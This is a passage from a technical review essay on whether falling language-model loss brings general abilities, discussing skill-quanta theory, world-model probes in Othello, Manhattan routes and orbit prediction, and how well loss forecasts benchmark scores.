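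A commenter on Skalse's post offered a less demanding reply. A model that learns from millions of writers can average out their random slips, although it keeps any errors that most of them share. Skalse accepted that this might help in some domains. Reducing slips could matter a great deal in long arguments. Someone who gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has about a 0.004 per cent chance of completing a thousand steps without an error, but at 99.9 per cent the chance is 37 per cent. A model might therefore reach a new result using only steps that many people know, but averaging out slips doesn't help with discoveries that need a new kind of step.

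The objection also applies only to pretraining. Reinforcement learning rewards a correct answer whether or not a person would have written it.

Sutskever did not conclude that scaling prediction would be enough. He told Patel in 2023 that AGI would probably take a somewhat different form from the models of that time. In a second interview, *Ilya Sutskever* (Patel, 2025), he said that models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he dates the "age of scaling" to roughly 2020 to 2025 and expects another age of research to follow. These views are consistent with the compression argument, which describes an ideal that real networks may approach slowly.

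### Skills in order of frequency

A theory of what models learn as their loss falls might show that low loss requires general abilities, even if the argument cannot. The best-known such theory, by Michaud and colleagues, makes three assumptions.

1. Predicting text requires many separate skills or pieces of knowledge, called quanta. A model has either learned a given quantum or not.
2. Models learn the most useful quanta first, and scaling adds more of them in the same order.
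3. The frequencies with which the quanta matter follow a power law, so that a few matter very often and most matter rarely.

In the simplest version, each token depends on at most one skill. A model that has learned the first n skills then has the loss

L(n) = a + (b − a) × (p₍ₙ₊₁₎ + p₍ₙ₊₂₎ + …)

- p₍ₖ₎ is the share of tokens on which skill k matters. It is proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where α sets how quickly the frequencies fall.
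- b is the average loss on those tokens before the model learns the skill.
- a is the average loss on them afterwards.

The sum in brackets covers every skill the model still lacks. It shrinks roughly as 1/n^α, so the loss above the floor a is a power law in the number of skills the model has learned. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, this loss is also a power law in model size, with the same exponent α. Because there are many skills, the loss falls smoothly even though the model gains each one abruptly.

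The team first tested this on artificial data with 500 subtasks. In each, a small network had to determine whether three particular bits contained an odd number of ones. Networks learned each subtask suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can produce a scaling law when the data have the right structure.

Evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of models from the Pythia family, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, on about 10 million tokens. Across the first six sizes, loss fell as a power law with an exponent of 0.083, but the seventh did not fit. On some tokens the loss dropped abruptly at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes, which fits the theory only if these tokens depend on many skills. The team also grouped 10,000 tokens by how the smallest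 model processed them. Some groups corresponded to recognisable skills, such as continuing a numbered sequence. Group sizes fell with an exponent of about −1.24. The theory predicts −1.08, a difference within the uncertainty of at least 0.2.

Michaud and colleagues assume that everything a model learns is discrete, which they say is probably their riskiest assumption. They also treat skills as independent. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises this for leaving out how some skills build on others.

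The theory also conflicts with some of the measured exponents for data. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill, the data exponent should be α/(α + 1), where α is the exponent for model size, so it should always be smaller than α. The original 2022 constants roughly agree, since a size exponent of 0.34 implies 0.25 for data, close to the fitted 0.28. But in both the re-fitted formula and the 2020 laws, the data exponent is larger than the size exponent. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports a similar mismatch for training steps, where the theory usually predicts exponents that are too low.

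If the theory is roughly right, it partly supports each reading. Scaling does add skills, but a model learns a skill only if the training text contains enough examples of it, and repeating the same text does not help, as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out in a version of the derivation for repeated data. The theory also doesn't specify whether a quantum is a general method, like addition, or a single fact.

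A power law can also arise without any skills, so the shape of the curve cannot show which kind of learning produced it. Michaud and colleagues mention an earlier model by Marcus Hutter in which a system learns a feature as soon as it has seen it once. The learner only memorizes, but if the frequencies of features follow a power law, so does its average error. *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws* (Bi and Calhoun, 2025) derives a power law for kernel regression, which predicts by comparing a new case with the training examples. In this derivation, the exponent depends on how smooth the target is and how redundant the data are. (The paper inverts one exponent in stating its main assumption, but the derivation works once this is corrected.)

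### Combinations of skills

On the general-ability reading, models must do more than learn skills one at a time. Arora and Goyal (2023) argue in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* that scaling also makes a model better at combining skills it has never seen together.

They begin with the part of the loss above the floor, which they call excess entropy. Their example is the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A human reader knows that "they" means the councilmen. If a model is asked who feared violence and gives each group a probability of one half, its loss is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, all of it excess. Misunderstandings therefore add to the part of the loss that scaling can remove. Since that part roughly halved in the earlier worked example, a small percentage change in total loss can accompany a large change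 in the number of mistakes.

The theory makes three main assumptions. The first is that an unknown process picks a random set of skills and writes a text that requires all of them. The second is that multiple-choice questions can test whether a model understands the text. The third is that a model's average loss on these questions matches its excess entropy to within a factor of about 1.1. Arora and Goyal prove that some questions of roughly this kind exist, but admit that the ones in their proof are fairly artificial.

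A model's competence in a skill is the share of questions it gets right on texts requiring that skill, and its competence in a combination of four skills is the share it gets right on texts requiring all four. The main result is that competence in combinations improves almost as fast as competence in single skills. Roughly, this is because the skills are spread over the texts at random, so if the model makes mistakes on only a few texts, those texts cannot make up most of the examples of very many combinations.

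With 10,000 skills there are about 4 × 10¹⁴ sets of four, more than the number of tokens in any training run mentioned so far. A model that was competent at even a tenth of these sets would have to handle combinations that never appeared in its training data. Arora and Goyal use this to argue against the view that models only repeat their training data.

But the conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that skills are mixed at random, and real writers combine them in customary ways. Legal reasoning often appears with formal prose and seldom with organic chemistry, so the combinations missing from the training text are not a random sample. The theory also measures competence only on text from the same distribution as the training data. It therefore supports a moderate form of the general-ability reading, in which models recombine familiar skills, but gives no reason to expect skills that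 are not used in the training text. Arora and Goyal observe that the tasks models fail at tend to be very unlike ordinary text.

### Why larger models keep rare tasks

Neither theory explains why a small model fails to learn a rare skill even when it sees plenty of examples over a long training run. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, attribute this to competition between tasks during training. In a small model, parameter changes that help with common tasks overwrite what the model has just learned about a rare one, so it starts almost from scratch when the next example arrives. A larger model has room to learn the common tasks thoroughly. Those tasks then cause only small parameter changes, so what the model learns about the rare task can accumulate.

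To test this, the team trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens, and inserted examples of two new tasks into the text. Both tasks used a set of 100 randomly chosen tokens. One was to compare two tokens according to a hidden ordering, and the other was to add them as people add hours on a clock. Each task had 10,000 possible pairs, and the team kept half of them for testing. The examples appeared as often as about a thousand times per batch and as rarely as once every ten batches.

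Larger models learned tasks from much less frequent examples than smaller ones did. They also did well on pairs they had not seen, so they had learned more than a list of answers. Another experiment kept the total number of examples the same but bunched them together, with longer gaps between bunches. Longer gaps led to worse results, as one would expect if models forget between examples. Measurements of the parameter changes also fit this explanation. Ordinary text often pushed the relevant neurons along the direction that mattered for the comparison task in a model with 20 million parameters, but had almost no effect in that direction in a model with a billion.

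This is good evidence that scale itself can help a model learn a rule from rare examples, although it comes from two small artificial tasks and models far smaller than the largest in use. It does not show that a model can learn a rule without any examples. Huang and colleagues suggest that adding more examples of a task may teach it more efficiently than building a larger model, and someone with the coverage reading would also recommend adding examples.

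### What a rare skill does to the average

In the theory by Michaud and colleagues, learning a skill lowers the average loss by the share of tokens on which it matters, multiplied by the improvement on those tokens. Suppose a skill matters on one token in 10,000, and learning it reduces the loss there from 5 nats to 1. The average falls by

(5 − 1) × 1/10,000 = 0.0004 nats

The probability the model assigns to the correct answer on these tokens has risen from 0.7 per cent to 37 per cent. But the average loss would fall by the same amount if the model became 0.01 nats better at predicting commas, assuming one token in 25 is a comma.

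In the earlier worked example, a hundredfold increase in computation lowered the predicted loss by about 0.13 nats. A reduction of that size could come from learning more than 300 skills of this kind, or from becoming slightly better at everything common without learning any of them. Two models with the same average loss can therefore have quite different abilities.

A falling average loss is not evidence for the general-ability reading, because reasoning may matter on too few tokens to affect the average noticeably. But supporters of the coverage reading cannot dismiss a fall of a few per cent as too small to matter, since it could reflect hundreds of new abilities. Gains in what a model can do therefore need not shrink when improvements in loss do.

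Researchers can learn more by breaking down the average loss. Michaud and colleagues found that the Pythia models had a loss close to zero on a large share of tokens, and that most of the average came from tokens with losses of about 3.5 to 7 nats. Some of those tokens may require a skill that the models lack. Others may be impossible to predict, such as the name of a character who has just appeared. Arora and Goyal point out that telling the two apart requires knowing how certain a human reader would be, which can't be determined from the text alone. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites recent work by Kangaslahti and colleagues, who split the loss by groups of examples and found sudden improvements that were not visible in the average.

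Michaud and colleagues suggest that researchers could forecast when a skill will appear by estimating how often it would help predict the training text. They could do this for arithmetic by counting the sums in the text, but nobody yet knows which tokens to count for a skill such as planning an experiment.

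## Checking whether a model learned the rule behind its data

The compression argument does not show whether real networks reach low loss by learning the process behind their data or by collecting local patterns. Researchers can check this when they know the process exactly, as with the rules of a board game, a street map or the law of gravity. They train a model to predict sequences the process produced, then look for signs of the process in the model. Researchers often call a model's internal version of such a process a world model.

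### Why accurate predictions leave the question open

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, use Connect Four as an example. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until the board is full. A predictor that always gives each column a probability of one seventh uses no information about the board. Yet its choices are legal in over 99 per cent of positions, because each column stays open until it holds 1,000 discs. If the players choose columns at random, its loss is also close to the lowest possible, because even a perfect predictor could do no better until a column fills up.

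Vafa and colleagues prove that a model that identifies exactly the legal moves in every position has recovered the whole process. As the example shows, a model that is almost always right may still have recovered almost none of it. Two positions can allow the same next moves and differ only many moves later, so a test of only the next move can miss the difference.

Researchers therefore use other checks, each with its own weakness.

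- They can train a probe, a small separate classifier, to read a fact such as the colour of a disc from the model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes a sequence). A successful probe shows that the information is there. However, the model may not use it, and a powerful probe may work out the fact for itself.
- They can intervene, changing the activations until the probe reads a different fact, and see whether the model's predictions change to match.
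- They can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further, on a new task that depends on the same process. A model that has learned the process should need few examples, but the extra training also alters the model.

### A board inside a model trained on moves

In Othello, two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line between two of their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of the squares played, without the board or the rules. On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. The model could not have done this by memorising games, because the rate rose only to 0.02 per cent when the team picked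 one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, and trained again.

The team then used probes to read the state of each square. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of activations, got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong. Slightly more complex probes got as few as 1.7 per cent wrong, compared with about 25 per cent on an untrained network.

The study's best evidence comes from its interventions. The team changed the model's activations until the probe's reading of one square changed, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if they had stayed the same. On boards that no legal game can produce, the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The training games contained no such boards, so the model must have been using its internal representation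 of the board to work out the legal moves.

Later work has mostly strengthened this result. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that linear probes work after all if they classify each disc as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) addresses the objection that much of the board follows from the list of moves without computing any flips. It compares the probes with a baseline that uses who played where and when but ignores flips. The evidence for a board state holds up, most strongly when the probes classify discs as the current player's or the opponent's.

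The Othello model may compute the board using a collection of rules of thumb. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites an analysis that found the model's representation of the board to be fragmented, and the analysis itself describes a "bag of heuristics". Skalse offered such a collection as an alternative to reasoning, but if the analysis is right, it can produce an accurate board state even for impossible boards. Finding local rules inside a model therefore doesn't show that it can only handle familiar cases.

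The training data also made a large difference. Li and colleagues trained a second model on about 112,000 games from human championships, and 5 per cent of its top predictions were illegal moves. When Vafa and colleagues tested both models, the championship model usually treated two openings differently even when they led to the same board. It also broke down as soon as they forced unexpected moves on it, while the model trained on random games continued almost perfectly. The random games were more numerous and more varied, so this comparison cannot show whether the number or the variety of games mattered.

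### Routes through Manhattan

The main experiment by Vafa and colleagues used a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". One model learned from shortest routes. Another learned from "noisy" shortest routes, for which the team had randomly changed the lengths of streets to imitate traffic. A third learned from random walks. For new pairs of places, 97 per cent of the first model's routes were the shortest possible.

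The team then tested whether the models treated two routes to the same place as equivalent. If two drivers reach the same intersection by different routes and have the same destination, they can continue in exactly the same ways. The same-place score in the table is the share of such pairs of routes for which a model allowed the same continuations. The last column shows how often a model still reached the destination legally when each of its turns had a 10 per cent chance of being replaced by a random legal one.

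| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds current intersection | Same-place score | Success with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 10% | 8% |
| Noisy shortest | about 100% | 92% | 5% | 3% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

All three models seem to have learned the map by the two older measures, the legal-turn test and the probe, but the first two clearly fail the newer ones. Vafa and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the map from the random-walk model's routes, using real streets wherever they could. The result contained flyovers and streets whose labels contradicted their direction. As a control, they added random errors to routes from the real map at the same rate as the model's errors. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the model's mistakes were not just occasional random errors.

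Yet this model was the best of the three. It almost always told different places apart, and it completed 97 per cent of its routes even when the team replaced half its turns at random. The same-place score is also strict, so a score of 50 per cent doesn't mean that half the map is wrong. A pair of routes fails if the model allows even one continuation after one route but not the other, and a continuation counts as allowed only if the model gives each of its turns a probability above 1 per cent.

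The noisy-route model had about 17 times as many parameters as the shortest-route model and 14 times as many training tokens, but it did no better on the newer measures. The random-walk model was the same size as the noisy-route model, with less than three times as many tokens, and did far better. The routes differed in kind as well as amount, so this is not a clean test, but variety in the data seems to have mattered more than size, as the coverage reading predicts. However, the extra variety enabled the model to handle detours, which goes beyond repeating familiar routes.

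### Orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, took their next test from the history of physics. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions by treating their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applied to new problems. In that law, the force between a planet and its sun is

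F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

- m₁ and m₂ are the two masses.
- r is the distance between them.
- G is a constant of nature.

The team trained a model with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of simulated orbits in 10 million solar systems. Its predictions for new solar systems were very accurate. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the squared error from assuming that the planet would stay where it was.

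To see whether the model had learned Newton's mechanics, the team tested its inductive bias, meaning how it tends to generalize from few examples. They created 100 small tasks in which the right answer depended only on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 100 examples of each. A model that had learned Newton's mechanics would give related answers for orbits in similar physical states across tasks. This model often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

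The team also fine-tuned the model to predict the force itself, then searched for a short formula that matched its predictions. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The team ran the same search on the predictions of a simple method that used the true masses, positions and velocities, and it found the correct law every time. But all five wrong formulas describe the predictions of one fine-tuned model, so they may show only that no short formula fits those predictions well.

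In Othello, the same kind of test gave a more mixed result. A fine-tuned model tended to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves. This makes sense because distinguishing two boards lowers the training loss only when it affects the moves. Training on moves still helped with new questions about the board. A transformer (the type of network behind most language models) correctly identified which colour had more discs 96 per cent of the time with that training and 75 per cent without it.

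### Two replies to the orbit result

Fine-tuning may have destroyed the knowledge it was meant to reveal. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained model unchanged and used a linear probe to read the force. On solar systems unlike those in training, the probe's readings correlated at 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw positions and 0.05 for a fully fine-tuned model. The team traced the damage to parts of the network that had encoded speed and distance. Every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, which they think encouraged the network to drop information it needed elsewhere.

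This objection is serious, but it applies to only part of the original result. The examples with a single stellar mass came from the test on our own solar system. In the search for a formula, Vafa and colleagues had fine-tuned the model on 9,000 systems with stars of many masses, and it still failed. The probe was also imprecise, since a correlation of 0.91 accounts for about 83 per cent of the variation in force. The formula that Internò and colleagues recovered contains an inverse-square term plus an extra term that Newton's law doesn't have. A probe alone also can't show that the model uses the force to predict orbits.

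Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. The original models predicted a simulated supernova badly, and linear probes on the unchanged networks reached a correlation of only about 0.2 with the energy of the gas. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, presumably by teaching the network the answer.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the original model's failure to its set-up. The model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, and at the start of training it had no information that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. By the end, it had learned only a blurred map of space in the part of the network that represents tokens. In a simpler problem, more data improved this map, but a larger token vocabulary made it worse. Compensating for a doubled vocabulary took about 2.2 times as much data. Using more numbers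 to represent each token hardly helped beyond about eight.

The team then gave new models the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to make them robust. Models given 100 earlier positions encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well, while models given only two did the reverse. So this type of network can learn either Kepler's description or Newton's, depending on how many earlier positions it is given.

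The ellipse models also predicted better, so choosing the model with the lower error in this experiment would have meant choosing the one that had learned less about the force. The argument from low loss requires lower loss to push models toward rules that carry over to new problems, and here it did the opposite. Supporters of the general-ability reading can fairly reply that people also predict without knowing the law, as Kepler did, and that an ellipse is a real rule that holds for every planet orbiting a single star. But neither point shows that lower loss pushes models toward rules that also work on new problems.

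### Larger and more general models

All these models were small by current standards, and each learned from one narrow kind of data. Newton's law appears many times in the training data of a large language model, which might draw on it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested this on a small scale with OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. Each model received 450 positions of a planet, with the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. The prompt did not label the numbers as forces. Most of the predictions were poor, even though the masses within a solar system never change, so a model that guessed the inverse-square law would have had only one constant to find. The test covered only five solar systems, and stronger models have since replaced all three.

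In earlier work, Vafa, Chen and colleagues compared language models on seating puzzles with three people and three seats. They asked for solutions and also checked whether a model treated two sets of clues alike when both allowed the same seating arrangements. They tested two sizes of Llama-3, which gives a rough indication of the effect of scale.

| | Llama-3, 8 billion parameters | Llama-3, 70 billion parameters | GPT-4 |
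|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 85% | 98% | 100% |
| Same-state score | 18% | 25% | 21% |
| Differences between states found | 23% | 57% | 56% |

The larger Llama was much better at telling different states apart, but its gain on the same-state score is small enough to be chance. Even GPT-4, which solved every puzzle, got only 21 per cent on that score. These models predate those that reason at length before answering. Three people can sit in only six ways, so a model that wrote out the possibilities might do far better even if its pretraining loss were no lower.

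*From Word to World* (2025) tested language models as simulators that predict what happens next in text-based environments. In tightly structured environments, models with 1.5 billion parameters already captured the main dynamics, and larger models did little better. In open-ended environments, performance kept improving with size. This evidence on scale is harder to interpret because it relies on one-step accuracy, which proved misleading in the Manhattan case.

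In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) studied how activations change as Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters write out their reasoning. For legal problems, the number of dimensions needed to describe most of the variation fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger. For science it barely changed, from 237 to 235, and for mathematics it stayed at 501. Anderson concludes that scale reorganises reasoning in some fields but not others. The evidence for this is weak, because the two models come from different releases and so differ in more than size. The repeated value of 501 may also be a ceiling in the measurement, which would hide any change in mathematics. Even for legal problems, needing fewer dimensions doesn't show that a model has learned legal rules.

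Even a rising consistency score can mislead. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) points out that a model can avoid contradicting itself by never committing to an answer. It compared Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and found that the larger one contradicted itself less, mainly because it abstained more often.

### What to look for as models grow

A fair test would train models of many sizes on the same data, to separate the effect of size from the effect of variety in the data. If the general-ability reading is right, same-place scores and success with detours on the Manhattan routes should climb toward 100 per cent as loss falls, even if the routes become no more varied. If the coverage reading is right, next-turn predictions should keep improving while those scores level off, and the scores should rise again only when the team adds new kinds of route.

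Fine-tuning offers a similar comparison. If larger models are learning the rule, they should need fewer examples as they grow to apply it to a new quantity, and they should apply the same rule to every star. If they are adding local patterns, they should need new examples for each range of masses or distances. Researchers would have to run probes and interventions alongside this test, because fine-tuning can add or erase knowledge.

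Tests of large general models should use a rule invented after training ends, because a model may have memorized a familiar law. The new task must also be one where the candidate rules give different predictions. An ellipse and a force law give the same path for a planet orbiting one star, but different paths when a second star also pulls on the planet.

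## Checking whether lower loss brings higher task scores

Premise 2, that lower loss brings better performance on tasks, requires only that scores rise, however the model achieves them. For example, a model may do well on a physics exam without having learned Newton's law. The premise is therefore easier to test than claims about a model's inner workings. Researchers need models with different losses and a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

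Lower pretraining loss doesn't automatically bring higher task scores. A model's probability of giving the right answer is e^−ℓ, where ℓ is its total loss on the tokens of that answer. But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) points out that ℓ is not the pretraining loss, which is an average over every token of every document. If the training text contains nothing like the question, ℓ may depend on other things as well as the pretraining loss, such as model size.

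### From computation to a predicted score

Researchers usually forecast a benchmark score in two steps. They first train a series of small models and fit a curve for pretraining loss as a function of computation, as in the scaling laws. They then fit a second curve for the models' benchmark scores as a function of that loss. To forecast a larger model's score, they read its loss off the first curve and convert it to a score with the second. Some teams replace the pretraining loss with the loss on the benchmark's correct answers, which is closer to what the test measures. Meta did this for its Llama 3 models, according to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025).

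The second curve is usually S-shaped, because scores start at the level of guessing and cannot go above 100 per cent. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, fitted such a curve to scores on MMLU, the exam-style benchmark. With the signs arranged so that k is positive, it is

score = b + A / (1 + e^(k × (L − L₀)))

- L is the model's loss.
- b is the score at very high loss, usually the score from guessing.
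- A is the distance from b to the highest score the curve allows.
- L₀ is the loss at which the score has covered half that distance.
- k sets how steep the curve is.

For a test with four options per question, we can use the invented values b = 25 per cent, A = 60 points, L₀ = 2.0 nats and k = 10.

| Loss (nats) | Predicted score |
|---|---|
| 2.3 | 28% |
| 2.1 | 41% |
| 1.9 | 69% |
| 1.7 | 82% |

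Each row has a loss 0.2 nats lower than the one above. The middle drop adds 28 points to the task score and the other two add 13 each, so the same improvement in loss can produce very different gains. Converting a loss forecast into a task score also magnifies errors in the forecast. If a model's true loss is 2.0 nats, this curve gives it a score of 55 per cent, but a forecast of 2.1 nats would have led to a prediction of only 41 per cent.

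No model in the data that Gundlach and colleagues used had scored above 80 per cent, so their fitted ceiling of about 80 reflects the range of the data and is not evidence of a limit. They also calculated each model's loss from its size and training data, using the 2022 formula, so their fit relates scores to size and data rather than to measured loss.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that the S-shaped method assumes both that the curve has the right shape and that a model's average loss is enough to predict its score on every task. Premise 2 depends on the second assumption.

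### Forecasts that worked

The best-known success is OpenAI's forecast of how GPT-4, released in 2023, would perform on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. As Krajewski and colleagues recount, OpenAI fitted a power law to smaller models and extrapolated it to about a thousand times as much computation. It predicted GPT-4's mean log pass rate, where the pass rate is the share of a model's programs that work. On a log scale, going from one success in a thousand to one in a hundred counts as much as going from one in ten to every time, so the measure shows progress that an ordinary average would miss. OpenAI also noted that results on individual problems could get worse with scale while the average improved smoothly.

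Krajewski and colleagues, most of them at Apple, ran a more open test and released their results. They skip the loss and predict accuracy directly from computation:

−ln Q = A / C^α

- Q is accuracy, rescaled for multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1.
- C is training computation.
- A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark.

This power law alone produces an S-shaped accuracy curve. Suppose that ten times the computation halves −ln Q, which corresponds to α = 0.30. Every tenfold increase then replaces the accuracy with its square root, so a model that starts at 1 per cent goes to 10, 32, 56, 75 and 87 per cent. Accuracy rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, even though α stays constant.

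The team trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the law to the smaller runs, and forecast the scores of runs that used up to 6.7 times as much computation. The average error across twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. The direct method was also more accurate than the two-step method, which the team attributes to errors building up from one step to the next.

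These are good forecasts, but they cover less ground than the averages suggest. The team fitted the law only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, so it describes tasks that models have already begun to solve. The formula approaches perfect accuracy as computation grows because the team assumed that it would, so it is not evidence that scaling ends in perfect scores. An alternative version has a lower ceiling to allow for mislabelled questions. A quarter of the training text was code and mathematical reasoning, which the team included to follow progress in those fields. Anyone who accepts the coverage reading would have expected that mixture to bring steady gains on HumanEval and GSM8K.

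### Equal loss, equal scores

Loss and scores might be correlated only because both improve as models grow. A stricter test compares models of different sizes that have the same loss.

Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each and tested them at regular intervals on twelve benchmarks, half in English and half in Chinese. Plotted against loss, the scores of all three models fell on the same curve. The 6-billion-parameter model reached a given loss later in training than the 32-billion one, but then scored about as well. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion training tokens, largely fell on the same curves, as did most published results for Meta's first LLaMA models. Early in its training, though, the largest LLaMA model did worse than smaller ones with the same loss.

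In these experiments, larger models do better because they reach a lower loss, and a small model trained long enough to reach the same loss does equally well. However, Du and colleagues trained all of their own models on the same mixture of text, split into tokens the same way.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, asked which of these conditions matter. They collected over 6,000 saved versions of models and compared the loss on ordinary text with the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. The two were related by

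L_test = K × (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

- L_text is the loss on ordinary text, and L_test the loss on the correct answers.
- E_text and E_test are the lowest losses that a model trained on that particular collection of text can reach on each.
- K and κ are fitted constants.

The team then changed one factor at a time to see whether the curve moved. Model size, input length and the settings of the training algorithm made almost no difference. Replacing Llama's transformer with Mamba, a network of a very different design, shifted the curve only slightly. Changing the training text moved it a lot, and even removing duplicates from one collection shifted it slightly.

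A lower loss on the right answers doesn't guarantee more right answers, though. A Mamba model in this study never scored above chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, even though its loss on the answers followed the curve as closely as elsewhere. The probability of the right answer had risen, but the probabilities of the wrong ones had presumably risen too.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, checked accuracy as well. They trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters on text from one collection, repeating it many times in some runs and adding paraphrases by another language model in others. Average accuracy on five benchmarks depended on the loss alone, whichever method had produced it. On harder tests such as GSM8K, the models scored too close to chance for their accuracy to be compared, so the team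 could compare only their losses on the answers.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call this pattern the perplexity-capability correspondence (perplexity is e raised to the loss) and say that it holds as long as the pretraining data stay the same. They adopt it from Mayilvahanan and colleagues as a working assumption, so their paper adds little evidence for it.

### Tasks that break the pattern

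Loss tracks average scores much more closely than scores on single tasks. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares a baseline with seven models trained on altered copies of the same text. All seven beat the baseline's mean accuracy of 41.0 per cent on five benchmarks. But the model with the lowest loss, 3.792 nats, scored 42.9 per cent, while one with a loss of 3.870 scored 43.3 per cent. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that accuracy on a single task can vary considerably from one saved version of a model to the next, especially in small models.

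Noise of this kind shrinks with more questions and more tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, argue that the problem goes beyond noise. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that the score followed a straight line, after a simple transformation of the loss, on only 18 of them (39 per cent). On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend.

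The 61 per cent of tasks counted as failures include some on which lower loss helped. If scores stay flat and then shoot up, the task counts as a failure because a straight line could not have predicted the rise, even though the models got better at it. Some of the irregularity also comes from how the models were tested. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, went up and down in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which offered a different number of answer choices. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend among models with similar losses, but a trend emerged over a wider range of losses. Only tasks with no trend or with falling scores count against premise 2, and Lourie and colleagues show that at least some popular benchmarks behave this way in some settings.

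They also found that the answer can depend on which text researchers use to measure loss, so a claim that lower loss brings higher scores should specify that text. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on the RedPajama collection did better than models trained on another collection, C4, when both had the same loss on C4. When the team compared models with the same loss on computer code instead, those trained on C4 did better.

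Scores that fall as models grow, which researchers call inverse scaling, are the most awkward case for premise 2. Suppose a test requires a model to copy out a well-known proverb with its last word changed. A larger model has learned the proverb better and may be more likely to write the usual ending. That tendency lowers the loss on ordinary text, where the usual ending is the right prediction, but it also lowers the score on this test. Lourie and colleagues (2026) mention U-shaped cases, in which scores fall and then recover as models grow. Inverse scaling therefore refutes the claim that lower loss helps on every task, but a decline over one range of model sizes may not continue over the next.

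### When the model with the higher loss does better

Developers rarely use a model straight after pretraining. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model with the lowest pretraining loss is still the best after fine-tuning. They varied weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly toward zero at each training step. They then fine-tuned the models on a range of tasks, including six that require written-out reasoning.

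One group consisted of models from the OLMo-2 family with a billion parameters and 140 tokens per parameter.

| Weight decay | Pretraining loss (nats) | After fine-tuning on reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (the usual setting) | 2.6088 | Worst of the three |
| 0.3 | 2.6208 | Best of the three |
| 1.0 | 2.7064 | Better than the usual setting |

The first and last rows differ in loss by nearly 0.1 nats, about three-quarters of the reduction from a hundredfold increase in computation in the earlier worked example. The comparison is loose because the two figures come from different text, but it suggests that a choice of training setting can outweigh a gap in loss that would take far more computation to close through scale.

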